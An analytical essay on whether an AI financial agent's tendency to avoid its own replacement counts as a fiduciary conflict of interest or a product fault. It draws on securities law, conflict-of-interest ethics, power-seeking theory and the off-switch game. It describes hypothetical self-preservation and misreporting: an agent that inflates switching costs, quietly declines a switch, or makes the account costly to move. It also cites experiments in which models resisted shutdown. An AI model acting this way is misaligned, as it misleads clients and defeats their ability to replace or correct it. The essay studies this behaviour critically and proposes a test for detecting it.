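# An AI agent's stake in its own continuation as a fiduciary conflict of interest

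## Fiduciary duty, conflicts of interest and AI agents that handle client money

A fiduciary is a person or firm that the law requires to act for someone else's benefit within an agreed task. Trustees, company directors, lawyers and, in the United States, investment advisers are fiduciaries. People usually hire an adviser because they lack the time or knowledge to do the work themselves, and for the same reason they cannot easily check it. This leaves room for conflicts of interest. For example, an adviser who earns a fee for as long as the client stays has a reason to recommend staying, whether or not that is good for the client.

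In 2026 several financial firms began offering advice or trading through AI agents, which are language-model systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as access to a brokerage account. In some experiments, language models have acted to avoid shutdown or replacement. If an agent with that tendency had to advise a client on whether to replace it, its advice might be biased in the same direction as the human adviser's, even though the agent earns no fee and may have no motive in the proper sense. An agent's *stake in continuation*, or stake, is its tendency to favour outcomes in which it stays in use. The term describes behaviour and does not imply consciousness.

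Lawyers could classify an AI agent's stake in its own continuation in at least three ways. It might be a conflict of interest, a concept securities law has long applied to human advisers. It might be a product fault. Or it might be a side issue, because the stake that needs regulating belongs to the firm that collects the fee. The classification matters because a firm can often keep a conflict if it tells clients about it, while a manufacturer is generally expected to fix a faulty product rather than disclose the fault and keep selling it.

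### Advisers, brokers and their duties

The main federal statute is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The law firm Debevoise, in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), summarizes the Act's definition of an investment adviser as a person or firm in the business of providing advice, recommendations or analysis on securities for compensation. Such an adviser must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies, so an AI tool that generates investment advice could trigger registration. Because the tool is neither a person nor a firm, the obligation would in practice fall on the company behind it.

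Brokers, who carry out other people's trades, work under different rules from registered advisers. When a broker recommends something to a retail customer, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest sets the standard, with its own requirements on disclosure, care and conflicts. Registered advisers owe two fiduciary duties under the Advisers Act.

The duty of care requires the adviser to work competently and make proper inquiries. Advice must fit the client's objectives, risk tolerance and need for ready cash. According to Debevoise, an adviser who passes on an AI's suggestion without understanding the reasons for it risks breaching this duty and cannot use the AI as a defence. The firm and its human professionals are responsible for the recommendation.

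The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's. An adviser who overstates the cost of leaving in order to keep the account has a loyalty problem, even if its arithmetic is careful. Overstating the cost through careless arithmetic is instead a problem under the duty of care, although the client sees the same wrong number.

A conflict of interest is an interest that might incline an adviser, knowingly or not, to give advice that is not disinterested. Having one is no offence in itself, and most advisers have several. Regulators and firms have three broad ways of dealing with them:

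- **Disclosure** means telling the client about the conflict fully enough for the client to consent to it or refuse.
- **Mitigation** leaves the conflict in place while reducing its strength or its effect on the advice.
- **Prohibition** forbids the conflict, or the arrangement that creates it, whatever the client agrees to.

Disclosure, mitigation and elimination of conflicts can all appear in one contract. M1 Advisory, an SEC-registered adviser whose advice comes entirely from AI, requires its clients to hold an account with an affiliated broker, M1 Finance, which makes money from their trades and idle cash. M1 Advisory's *Investment Advisory Agreement* (2026) discloses this as a conflict. The firm mitigates it with internal policies and periodic reviews of how well the affiliate executes trades. The firm also eliminates another conflict by barring itself and its supervised staff from taking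 commissions for selling investments.

The SEC has brought cases against firms before over inadequate disclosure of automated systems. It charged the fund manager BlueCrest Capital with failing to tell investors that an algorithm was managing a significant part of their money and performing worse than the firm's human traders. According to Debevoise, BlueCrest had referred only generically to "quantitative strategies".

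### Agents that advise

An advisory agent makes recommendations for the client to act on, while an agent with discretionary authority can trade or move the client's assets without asking each time. The difference is mainly in permissions rather than the model's capability, since the same model can be used in either kind of product.

M1 Advisor, which M1 Advisory sells, is the clearest case of a system that only gives advice, because it cannot place trades or move money. Cohen (2026) reports in *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* that the Chicago investing platform M1 launched it on October 6, 2026. Clients ask it questions in a chat window, and it answers using their live positions, purchase prices and cash. M1's founder, Brian Barnes, gave the example of a client who wants to know which shares to sell to cover a tax bill.

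No human at the firm gives client-specific advice either. M1 Advisory has 14 employees, none in an advisory role, and the client agreement forbids staff from writing or altering recommendations. Nobody reviews accounts client by client. The firm reported $1.48 billion in non-discretionary assets across 11,400 accounts on the advisory arm's books, or about $130,000 per account. It filed those numbers on October 1, five days before the launch, so they don't measure how many clients have since followed the AI's advice.

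M1 Advisory is a *deployer*, a company that offers an agent to clients. It uses models trained by *developers*, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and the agreement lets it change models and providers without notifying clients. Replacement can therefore happen in two ways. A client can leave M1 for another service, or M1 can put a new model inside M1 Advisor while the client carries on as before. Barnes told Cohen that the company is the fiduciary "whichever model is underneath". This establishes who is responsible for bad advice, but leaves open whether a model might behave differently when its own replacement is the subject.

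M1 charges no advisory fee through the end of 2027. Still, M1 Advisory's *Form CRS Customer Relationship Summary* (2026), a short document for retail clients, acknowledges that fees based on assets would reward the firm for encouraging clients to add money and stay invested. The summary, dated July, allows for a fee of up to 0.20% a year. M1 has since told Cohen that the same figure in its brochure filing was left over from an early draft and no longer applies.

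### Agents that trade

Other companies have given agents much more power. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood let customers connect outside agents to their accounts. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) describes agents that could buy and sell shares without the customer approving each transaction. Customers can limit what an agent spends, and Robinhood (2026) promised that customers could disable an agent instantly.

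That version suited people comfortable with technical tools. In late September Robinhood opened a simpler one to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, watched a demonstration in which a user named the agent, picked a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gave it instructions in plain English. These could be as simple as buying $200 of Ford stock, or standing orders to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. Each agent gets a dedicated account. Users can cap the size of its trades and require it to seek final approval before a transaction, but approval is optional. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents using the earlier tool, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform.

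Other firms besides Robinhood also let AI assistants trade for customers. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, launched a service in June that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments within limits the user sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Hong's *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (2026) reported in August that Scalable Capital, in Germany, had begun letting customers trade and set up savings plans by prompting an AI assistant. Charles Schwab has been more careful, with an October pilot that connects traders' own AI models to its systems but bars the models from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

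Human advisers are also starting to use agents in the back office for tasks such as spotting inconsistencies in client data and producing reports. Lisa Salvi of Schwab's adviser business says in *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails* (Burton, 2026) that firms should first determine whether an agent can read, write or delete data, and that a person should review every use.

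The firm behind M1 Advisor accepts fiduciary duties, but M1 Advisor cannot trade. Robinhood hosts agents that can trade, but maintains that hosting them is not financial advice. It compares an agent's suggestions and actions to a customer asking the internet or a friend. It is unclear whether courts or the SEC will accept that comparison, and Roberts found it unclear who would be liable if something went wrong. An agent that trades without final approval is exercising something very like discretionary authority, whatever the law ends up calling it.

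In a letter to the SEC's chairman on June 23, 2026, House Democrats Foster and Sherman (2026) asked for the Commission's views on brokerage and investment advice through AI agents. They wanted clarity on the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and even "AI agents themselves", in the words of the press release from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026).

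### What FINRA has told brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, publishes an annual report on the risks it wants those firms to watch. The 2026 edition came out on December 9, 2025 and was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, as Debevoise noted in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

*GenAI*, the generative AI section of FINRA's report, describes agents as systems that can plan, decide and act towards a goal without predefined rules. FINRA warns that they may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give, and reason through so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. They may also mishandle sensitive data or lack the specialist knowledge a task needs. The listed risk closest to an agent's stake in its own continuation is a badly designed reward function, the score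 that training pushes a model to raise, which could lead an agent to optimise for decisions that hurt investors. An agent that learned to prefer its own retention would fit that description, but FINRA does not mention the possibility, and it treats the reward problem as a design fault rather than a conflict of interest.

The report leaves the remedies fairly open, suggesting that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to place human review, and how to track and restrict what the agent does. In a January 2026 blog post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, listed the kinds of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. Most do office work such as fraud detection or software development, but one kind devises and executes trading strategies.

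The 2027 edition, published on December 7, 2026, is more concrete. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now say they use generative AI, double the share a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems that trade, make payments or modify accounts. Read literally, the last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the millions of trades agents make each day at Robinhood, though Robinhood might answer that those agents work for its customers, not for the firm. FINRA's suggestions are also addressed to brokers and are not new law, and a registered adviser such as M1 Advisory answers to the SEC.

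### A $300,000 account

In a hypothetical case, a client has $300,000 with an AI agent, the *incumbent*, that charges 0.25% a year, or $750. Another agent of equal quality, the *successor*, charges 0.15%, or $450. Switching costs $100 once and saves the client $300 a year, or $25 a month, so the client recovers the cost in four months.

Now suppose the incumbent puts the switching cost at $1,000, though everything else it tells the client may be true. At a saving of $25 a month, the switch appears to take 40 months to pay back.

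| | Actual cost: $100 | Incumbent's figure: $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to pay back | 4 months | 40 months |
| Net result after 1 year | $200 gain | $700 loss |
| Net result after 2 years | $500 gain | $400 loss |
| Net result after 5 years | $1,400 gain | $500 gain |

The table holds the balance at $300,000 and ignores investment returns. Even with the inflated figure, switching leaves the client better off over five years, so a client who calculates that far ahead would still leave. The false number harms clients who look only a year or two ahead, or who hear "more than three years" and drop the subject.

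A biased estimate of switching costs is hard to detect because honest estimates vary so much. Under M1's terms, a client can stop taking its advice without penalty and keep the brokerage account at no cost. But a client who moves the whole account elsewhere has to sell any fractional shares, which M1 Advisory warns cannot transfer as they are, and may owe tax on the sale. The true cost might be zero for one client and $1,000 for another. The incumbent is better placed than anyone to calculate it, because it has the purchase price of every holding.

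In one variant of the case, the agent only advises on the switch. The client asks whether to leave, gets the $1,000 figure and decides. The answer is on record, so the client can compare it with the successor's terms or show it to somebody else. It is harder to prove that the answer is biased, because one bad estimate might be random variation. M1 warns its clients that the same question can produce different recommendations at different times, even when nothing in their finances has changed.

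In the other variant, the agent has authority to carry out the switch. Say the client has told it to move the account whenever the savings from an equally good service would cover the cost of switching within a year. The agent estimates that switching would cost $1,000, calculates that the savings would take 40 months to cover it, and does nothing. The client gets no recommendation to question and keeps paying an extra $300 a year. No one will notice the decision unless the deployer logs the calculation and someone reads the log.

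An agent with trading authority could reach the same result another way. In the months before the client asked about leaving, it could fill the account with holdings that are expensive to move, so that the $1,000 estimate would be correct.

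## The case for calling the agent's stake a conflict of interest

A client who gets the $1,000 figure usually cannot find out why it is so high. For human advisers, US securities law makes that question largely unnecessary. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) requires an adviser to eliminate or disclose every conflict of interest that might incline the adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. Because the conflict only has to be one that "might incline" the adviser, nobody has to show that any piece of advice was actually slanted. A sincere adviser can have a conflict too, since the influence may be unconscious.

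According to the SEC, the duty of loyalty applies to all the advice an adviser gives an existing client, including advice on investment strategy, the type of account and hiring a sub-adviser. The SEC's examples don't include advice on replacing the adviser itself, but it would be strange if the duty covered advice on hiring a sub-adviser and not advice on keeping the adviser.

The duty falls on the firm, not on the agent it uses to produce advice. This distinction matters less in practice because M1 Advisory's staff can't alter recommendations, so anything that biases the model's answer also biases the firm's advice.

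### SEC v. Capital Gains

The phrase "consciously or unconsciously" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). Capital Gains Research Bureau published a monthly investment report for about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions between March and November 1960, it bought shares in a company shortly before recommending them for long-term investment. Each time, the price and trading volume rose within a few days of the report, and the firm sold its shares at a profit. It did not tell its subscribers about this practice, known as scalping.

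The SEC asked for an injunction requiring the firm to disclose its dealings, and lost twice. The trial court read "fraud" and "deceit" in the Advisers Act in their technical sense and found that the SEC had shown neither an intent to injure clients nor any loss to them. The appeals court agreed, five to four, noting among other things that nobody had proved the advice unsound.

The Supreme Court reversed, with one justice dissenting. It held that courts could order an adviser to disclose this practice even without proof that the adviser meant to harm clients or that clients lost money.

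The Court relied partly on the history of the Act, which grew out of an SEC study in the 1930s. Advisers themselves had told the study that the problem of bias was largely subconscious. The Court reasoned that Congress could hardly have required proof of intent if it wanted to expose unconscious bias. It added that intent and injury were requirements for damages suits between parties dealing at arm's length. An adviser is a fiduciary, and the SEC was asking only for disclosure, which the dissenting appeals judges had called a "mild prophylactic".

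The firm also argued that its advice was honest. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that regulators and courts should not have to untangle an adviser's motives. It cited a 1909 New York case about an adviser who had secretly taken payment to promote a stock. He said he honestly believed his subscribers would profit, but the New York court called his belief "wholly immaterial". In a footnote, the Supreme Court quoted an earlier decision to explain that courts judge an arrangement by what it tends to lead to, not by what happened in the particular case, because improper conduct "probably would be hidden and would not appear".

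That reasoning suits AI agents rather well. A single inflated estimate might be bias or random variation, and a regulator that had to prove an agent's intent would first have to show that the agent can have intentions. A regulator seeking the remedy the SEC wanted in 1963 would not have to settle either question. Some other remedies are harder to get. The SEC notes that one antifraud clause of the Act requires only negligence, while another requires scienter, roughly a knowing or reckless state of mind.

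The conflict in the case was about money, however, which limits how far the case can be extended. The 1930s study's discussion of subconscious bias was also about money, specifically advice that might bring the adviser a financial benefit "other than the fee for his advice". An agent receives neither the fee nor any other financial benefit. Even for a human adviser, the passage excludes the most common reason for wanting to be kept on, which is to keep earning the fee. The SEC's 2019 wording is broader and covers all conflicts of interest, but it doesn't define "interest".

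### Conflicts as threats to judgement

Philosophers and ethicists have worked on that definition, and their accounts depend less on money. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an engineer whom a university wants on a committee that distributes research grants. He plans to apply for one of the grants and warns the university's vice-president, who suggests that he take no part in decisions that directly affect him. But he would still judge the proposals that compete with his own.

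Davis argues that a professional can fail in competence, by not knowing what the job requires, or in independence. An engineer fails in independence when pressures or loyalties make her less likely to do the job as a competent colleague would. The first failure corresponds fairly closely to a breach of the duty of care, and the second to a breach of the duty of loyalty.

In Davis's account, the engineer may favour himself without noticing, or he may "bend over backward to be fair" and judge his rivals too gently. Nobody, including the engineer, can predict which. Valsan (2016), in *Fiduciary Duties, Conflict of Interest and Proper Exercise of Judgment*, reports that Davis compares a conflict of interest to dirt in a sensitive gauge. The dirt makes the readings unreliable, and subtracting a fixed amount can't correct them.

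Suppose a developer trains an AI agent hard against self-preservation, meaning behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The agent might then estimate the cost of switching at zero when it is really $1,000, and persuade clients to leave when they should stay. It would have no stake in its own continuation and, if anything, would have a stake in being replaced. On Davis's account, its judgement about its own replacement would still be unreliable, and the client would still need a warning.

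Valsan sets out Davis's formal definition. A person has a conflict of interest if a relationship requires him to exercise judgement in another's service and he has an interest that tends to interfere with the proper exercise of that judgement. Judgement here means a decision for which no fixed procedure gives the answer, unlike a routine decision, which has "something like" an algorithm.

Davis's distinction between routine work and judgement concerns the task, so it applies to an AI agent even if the agent is nothing but an algorithm. Adding up transfer fees is routine whoever does it, but deciding whether a successor is of equal quality, or how much weight to give a possible tax bill, takes judgement. Clients pay for agents partly because no simple formula settles such questions.

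Dennis Thompson, writing about medicine in 1993, defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* builds on Thompson's work. In medicine, primary interests include patients' welfare and sound research. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more.

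According to the National Academies, the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. Calling something a conflict is a judgement about the situation, so a doctor who has one need not take offence. Looking into motives would be intrusive and usually fruitless, and many of the people who rely on a professional's decisions can't judge them. Intrusion is little concern with an AI agent, because a firm can search its logs without invading its privacy in any ordinary sense. The other points apply to M1's clients about as well as to patients.

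So a conflict needn't involve money, a guilty mind, or an adviser who is trying to benefit itself. Valsan stresses that an interfering interest usually skews the adviser's view of what is good for the client. A fiduciary who consciously pursues an unauthorised gain has a conflict too, but is also misappropriating.

The closest precedent for the incumbent agent may be *Re Skeats's Settlement* (1889), an English trust case that Valsan discusses. The people with the power to appoint "any other person" as a trustee appointed themselves. Justice Kay held the appointment invalid. He thought no human being could be free of "some bias one way or the other" about his own fitness for the job. Although Kay was describing human beings, an AI agent that advises on its own replacement is in much the same position.

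That exception matters because the usual explanation of unconscious bias relies on human psychology. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, argue that self-interest works automatically and exerts a visceral pull that people often fail to notice, while professional duties take deliberate thought. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, give the example of an auditor who desperately wants to keep a client. The auditor's motive is obvious, but why an AI agent would want to continue has to be explained.

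### Why an agent might favour staying without wanting to live

The standard explanation comes from Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-seeking systems of any design will develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates this with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot has no feelings about existing, but it can't win any more games if someone switches it off, so a robot that plans well enough will count being switched off as a loss.

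Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, applies the same reasoning to recent experiments in which models resisted shutdown or replacement. Chin attributes this behaviour to the combination of a goal, an environment and the available actions rather than to an inner will to continue, which resembles the ethicists' view that a conflict belongs to a situation. Chin adds that none of the research groups behind the experiments claims that today's models have a stake in their own existence. "Stake" here means that the model's existence matters to it, which is a much stronger claim than that its behaviour favours staying in use.

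In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of Omohundro's argument into a theorem. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward in each, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. They define the agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could obtain from there across many possible goals.

A small example shows why shutdown scores badly. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state, as it is after shutdown, can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers, so having a choice raises the expected reward even before anyone knows what the goal is.

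Suppose the agent cares only about the long run and must end up in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. With random rewards, shutdown is best a quarter of the time, and some way of staying on is best the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this using symmetry. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then swapping rewards between states turns any goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. So in many environments that include shutdown, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

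The theorem describes optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible, and trained models may not behave that way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. It also cites Turner's own argument that trained policies don't optimise for reward. Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 to goals that an agent learns in training, but their argument is also formal.

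*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds a different gap in the work of Turner and colleagues, who offer little argument that an agent that avoids shutdown would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Arguments about human disempowerment need that step. The gap matters little here, because a tendency to avoid being switched off would be enough to give an AI adviser a conflict of interest, even if it never accumulated resources in this way.

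A bigger difficulty is that replacement isn't quite the same as shutdown. Omohundro's point is often put as a joke Stuart Russell made famous, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, but somebody else can still fetch it. If an agent's goal really were the client's wealth, handing the $300,000 account to an equally good successor for $300 a year less would advance that goal, and the agent would have an instrumental reason to recommend its own replacement.

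An agent's goal therefore gives it a stake in its own continuation only under some conditions. The goal might refer to the agent's own work, such as maximising the return on accounts it manages or the number of tasks it completes. The successor might have a different goal, which the agent would regard as the wrong one to pursue. Or the agent might believe that it serves the client better than the successor would, or that the client is about to make a mistake.

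### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical model of the possibility that the client is making a mistake. It describes a robot whose only goal is to do what is good for a human, but which isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the plan and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

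Suppose a robot believes its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the human approves the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the human's decision carries information the robot lacks.

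If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, the good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 6 − 6*e*. The bad plan goes ahead with probability *e*, which subtracts 4*e*. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*.

| Chance that the human errs | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
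| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

Deferring stops being better than acting when the human's chance of error, *e*, reaches 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot's plan is bad. The two values match because, when gains and losses are equal in size, a robot that thinks its plan is more likely good than bad should defer only while the human's chance of error is lower than its own. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan should therefore stop deferring once the human errs more than 5% of the time. Even a faultless human adds little then, since deferring is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 9.

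Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of its plan's value has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. Deferring would be wrong in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

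An AI adviser and its client are in a similar position, although the client is more capable than a toddler. The incumbent agent knows more about the account than the client does. It may well conclude that it is 95% likely to be right and that clients get such decisions wrong more than 5% of the time. If it plans to keep managing the account, the client's decision to leave is the off switch. Quoting $1,000 so that the client stays would be one way to disable that switch.

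The model partly supports the conflict-of-interest view, because it shows how an agent could resist replacement without any wish to survive, and it predicts the most resistance where the client is least able to check the advice. But the robot in the game has no interests apart from the human's. When it ignores the off switch, it does so for the human's benefit, perhaps mistakenly. A human adviser who lies to a client for the client's own good has still deceived the client, but we would hesitate to call that a conflict of interest.

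### From bias to interest

The argument is that the agent's advice leans towards keeping it in use, that this lean amounts to an interest in being kept, and that an interest that might incline an adviser's advice is a conflict. Experiments can test the first premise, and the SEC's wording and *Capital Gains* support the third. The argument depends mainly on the second premise.

The phrase "consciously or unconsciously" describes how an existing interest may affect an adviser, so it can't establish that an AI agent has an interest. Nobody needed to argue that the firm in *Capital Gains* had one, because it had sold its shares at a profit.

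A bias in one direction isn't enough to make a conflict of interest. A spreadsheet that counted a $100 transfer fee ten times would also put the switching cost at $1,000, but nobody would say it had a conflict of interest. Valsan notes that the standard account excludes factors such as loud noise and ill health, which can impair a person's judgement without giving that person an interest in anything.

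One could also require that staying be good for the agent, but that would probably defeat the argument, since critics will reply that the agent gains nothing. A weaker requirement is that the bias must depend on the agent's own position. A spreadsheet that overstates the cost of moving does so for every move, whoever benefits. An agent with a stake would overstate the cost of leaving it but state the cost of joining it accurately or too low. It might also favor itself in other ways, such as leaving out a cheaper service when it can't plausibly inflate a fee.

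I think the weaker requirement is better for advice, though it stretches the ordinary meaning of "interest". Conflict rules exist because clients can't tell when an adviser's position is distorting its judgement, and they have that problem whether or not the adviser enjoys being kept on. Most registered advisers are firms, which legally have interests even though they feel nothing. They are only a partial precedent, because a firm, unlike an agent, can own what it gains.

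On this reading, some of the behaviour the theory predicts is a conflict and some isn't. An agent whose goal refers to its own accounts has something to lose when the client leaves, even if the client gains, much like the auditor who wants to keep the business. The robot in the off-switch game is a harder case. If it overrates its own plans and the client's chance of error, better-calibrated estimates would fix the problem, which seems to fall under the duty of care. Justice Kay might have disagreed, since he thought nobody should judge his own fitness for a post, however honest he was.

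A *role-reversal test* could help tell these cases apart. It gives a model the same replacement decision twice, once as the incumbent and once as the successor. Suppose the model is told that the two services are equally good, so it has no grounds for thinking itself the better choice. If it estimates the cost of switching at $1,000 when the client would be leaving it and $100 when the client would be joining it, the error depends on its position, and "conflict of interest" is a fair description. A model that gives $1,000 both times is just bad at estimating switching costs.

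## The case for calling it a product fault

A critic could accept that a model quotes $1,000 when the client would be leaving it and $100 when the client would be joining it, and still deny that the model has a conflict of interest. A navigation app that always favours motorways is also biased, but drivers see this as a fault for the company to fix, not as evidence that the app has an interest of its own.

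The critic mainly argues that a conflict needs somebody who stands to gain. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't own property, sign a contract or be sued. It never receives the $750 fee. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, similarly treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A malfunction in the program therefore has the same legal consequences as a malfunction in any other instrument, even if the designer never anticipated it.

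Loyalty rules also work partly by making disloyalty unprofitable. A court can order a trustee to hand over money made improperly from the position, which deters other trustees. An agent has nothing to hand over, and the threat of a fine won't deter it. Retraining it, changing its instructions or replacing the model might well change its behaviour, but that is engineering work, and the duty of care already gives the firm a reason to do it.

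The critic's case is strongest when an agent resists replacement for the sake of the task, as the robot does in the off-switch game. Suppose the incumbent plans to sell a client's shares gradually to spread the tax over several years, judges that a successor would botch the plan, and so exaggerates the cost of switching. If the successor would have managed well, the incumbent has made a bad judgement on the client's behalf. Some experiments now try to distinguish this kind of resistance from an agent's preference for its own continuation.

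On this view, the firm has to test, supervise and correct the agent, and withdraw it if correction fails. Product liability law offers clients limited help, because US courts generally don't allow product liability claims in tort when the only loss is financial. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product but also excludes purely financial losses. A client who overpays by $300 a year would therefore have to rely mainly on the contract and the adviser's duty of care.

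### Role play

Language models sometimes talk as if they wanted to survive, but this may not be evidence against the critic. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers another explanation. A language model learns to continue text, and in a conversation it produces what a character would plausibly say next. Its training text includes many people who fear death and many fictional machines that resist being switched off, so a model cast as an AI under threat may simply be saying what such characters usually say.

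Shanahan and colleagues cited as one example Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. They argued that such a remark does not come from a single self. The model maintains a range of possible characters that fit the conversation so far, and regenerating the reply may produce a different one.

The incumbent's $1,000 figure could have a similar origin. Salespeople who talk customers out of leaving are common in fiction and in real life, and a model told that it is a client's adviser might start to play that part. The developer or deployer could try to fix this by training or instructing the model to play a different adviser. This supports the critic, although developers have since trained their models to keep a much steadier character than Bing Chat had. If the same character appears in every conversation and always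 wants to keep the client, it matters less that the model could in principle have played another.

Shanahan and colleagues recognized that role play can still cause harm. They remarked that a user tricked into sending money to a real bank account would take little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a part.

### Advisers who believe their own advice

The closest human evidence for the critic's view comes from *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021). People often blame costly financial advice on conflicts of interest, since advisers can earn commissions on the funds they sell. The paper tests this explanation by looking at what advisers bought for themselves.

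The data covered more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients at two large Canadian financial institutions between 1999 and 2013, and included personal accounts for most of the advisers. The advisers invested their own money much as their clients did. They traded often, chased recent returns and chose expensive, actively managed funds over cheap index funds. Advisers who recommended expensive funds only for the commission should have avoided them in their own accounts. After fees, the advisers' portfolios trailed benchmarks by roughly 3% a year, about as much as their clients' did.

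Most of the advisers seem to have believed their own advice. They kept investing the same way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade by saying they owned these funds too.

Conflict rules do little about advice of this kind. Disclosing a commission puts the client on guard against greed, but this adviser isn't greedy. Banning commissions removes an incentive that wasn't driving the recommendation. The adviser needs better training, or the firm needs to check the recommendations against evidence on costs and returns. Both remedies fall under the duty of care.

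An AI agent has no personal account to inspect. The nearest equivalent is to vary the role-reversal test by asking the agent about a client choosing between two other services. If the answer is still $1,000, the agent's error resembles the Canadian advisers' belief in active funds.

The study fits the AI case imperfectly. It concerns which investments advisers chose, not what they said when a client thought of leaving. The advisers' beliefs also suited the business. A firm that earns more from expensive funds has a reason to hire people who sincerely believe in them and to keep the ones who sell most. A firm's interest can therefore shape advice even when the employee giving it is sincere.

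### How US regulators have framed AI advice

US regulators have recently moved closer to the critic's position, at least in emphasis. The law firm Proskauer notes in *Risk #3* (2026) that the SEC has withdrawn a proposed rule on predictive analytics that focused on conflicts of interest. Proskauer expects the SEC to apply the duty of care to AI instead. Examiners would ask whether the adviser understood, tested and supervised the tool, rather than search the tool's inputs for signs that it might weigh the adviser's interests.

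This is a prediction by lawyers, and the duty of loyalty still applies. Writing in Law360 (2026), Theodore Edwards of Troutman Pepper Locke applies the duties of care and loyalty to AI. Under the duty of care, firms should be able to explain in plain English what a model does, have a reasonable basis for relying on its output, and keep monitoring it. When a tool stops performing as expected, they should adjust or retire it, identify the clients it affected and put things right. Under the duty of loyalty, his examples include a model that optimises for the adviser's revenue and one that steers trades to particular counterparties. In both, the interest belongs to the firm or its business partners, and none of his examples is a model that favours its own retention.

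Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, has mostly raised questions about AI without settling them. In a December 2025 speech, according to Proskauer, Daly asked who is liable when an AI's output is wrong and whether an AI agent might itself need to be registered. The second question is hard to reconcile with the argument that software is only an instrument. Daly's January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, dealt with how advisers vote clients' shares at company meetings. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reported Daly as saying that advisers may use AI for this, but that models that can carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement.

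In February Daly acknowledged that worries about liability were slowing the use of AI. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) says Daly pointed to earlier algorithmic models, which the industry had handled through standard disclosures and accepted compliance practices. By October Daly was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to a short summary in The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

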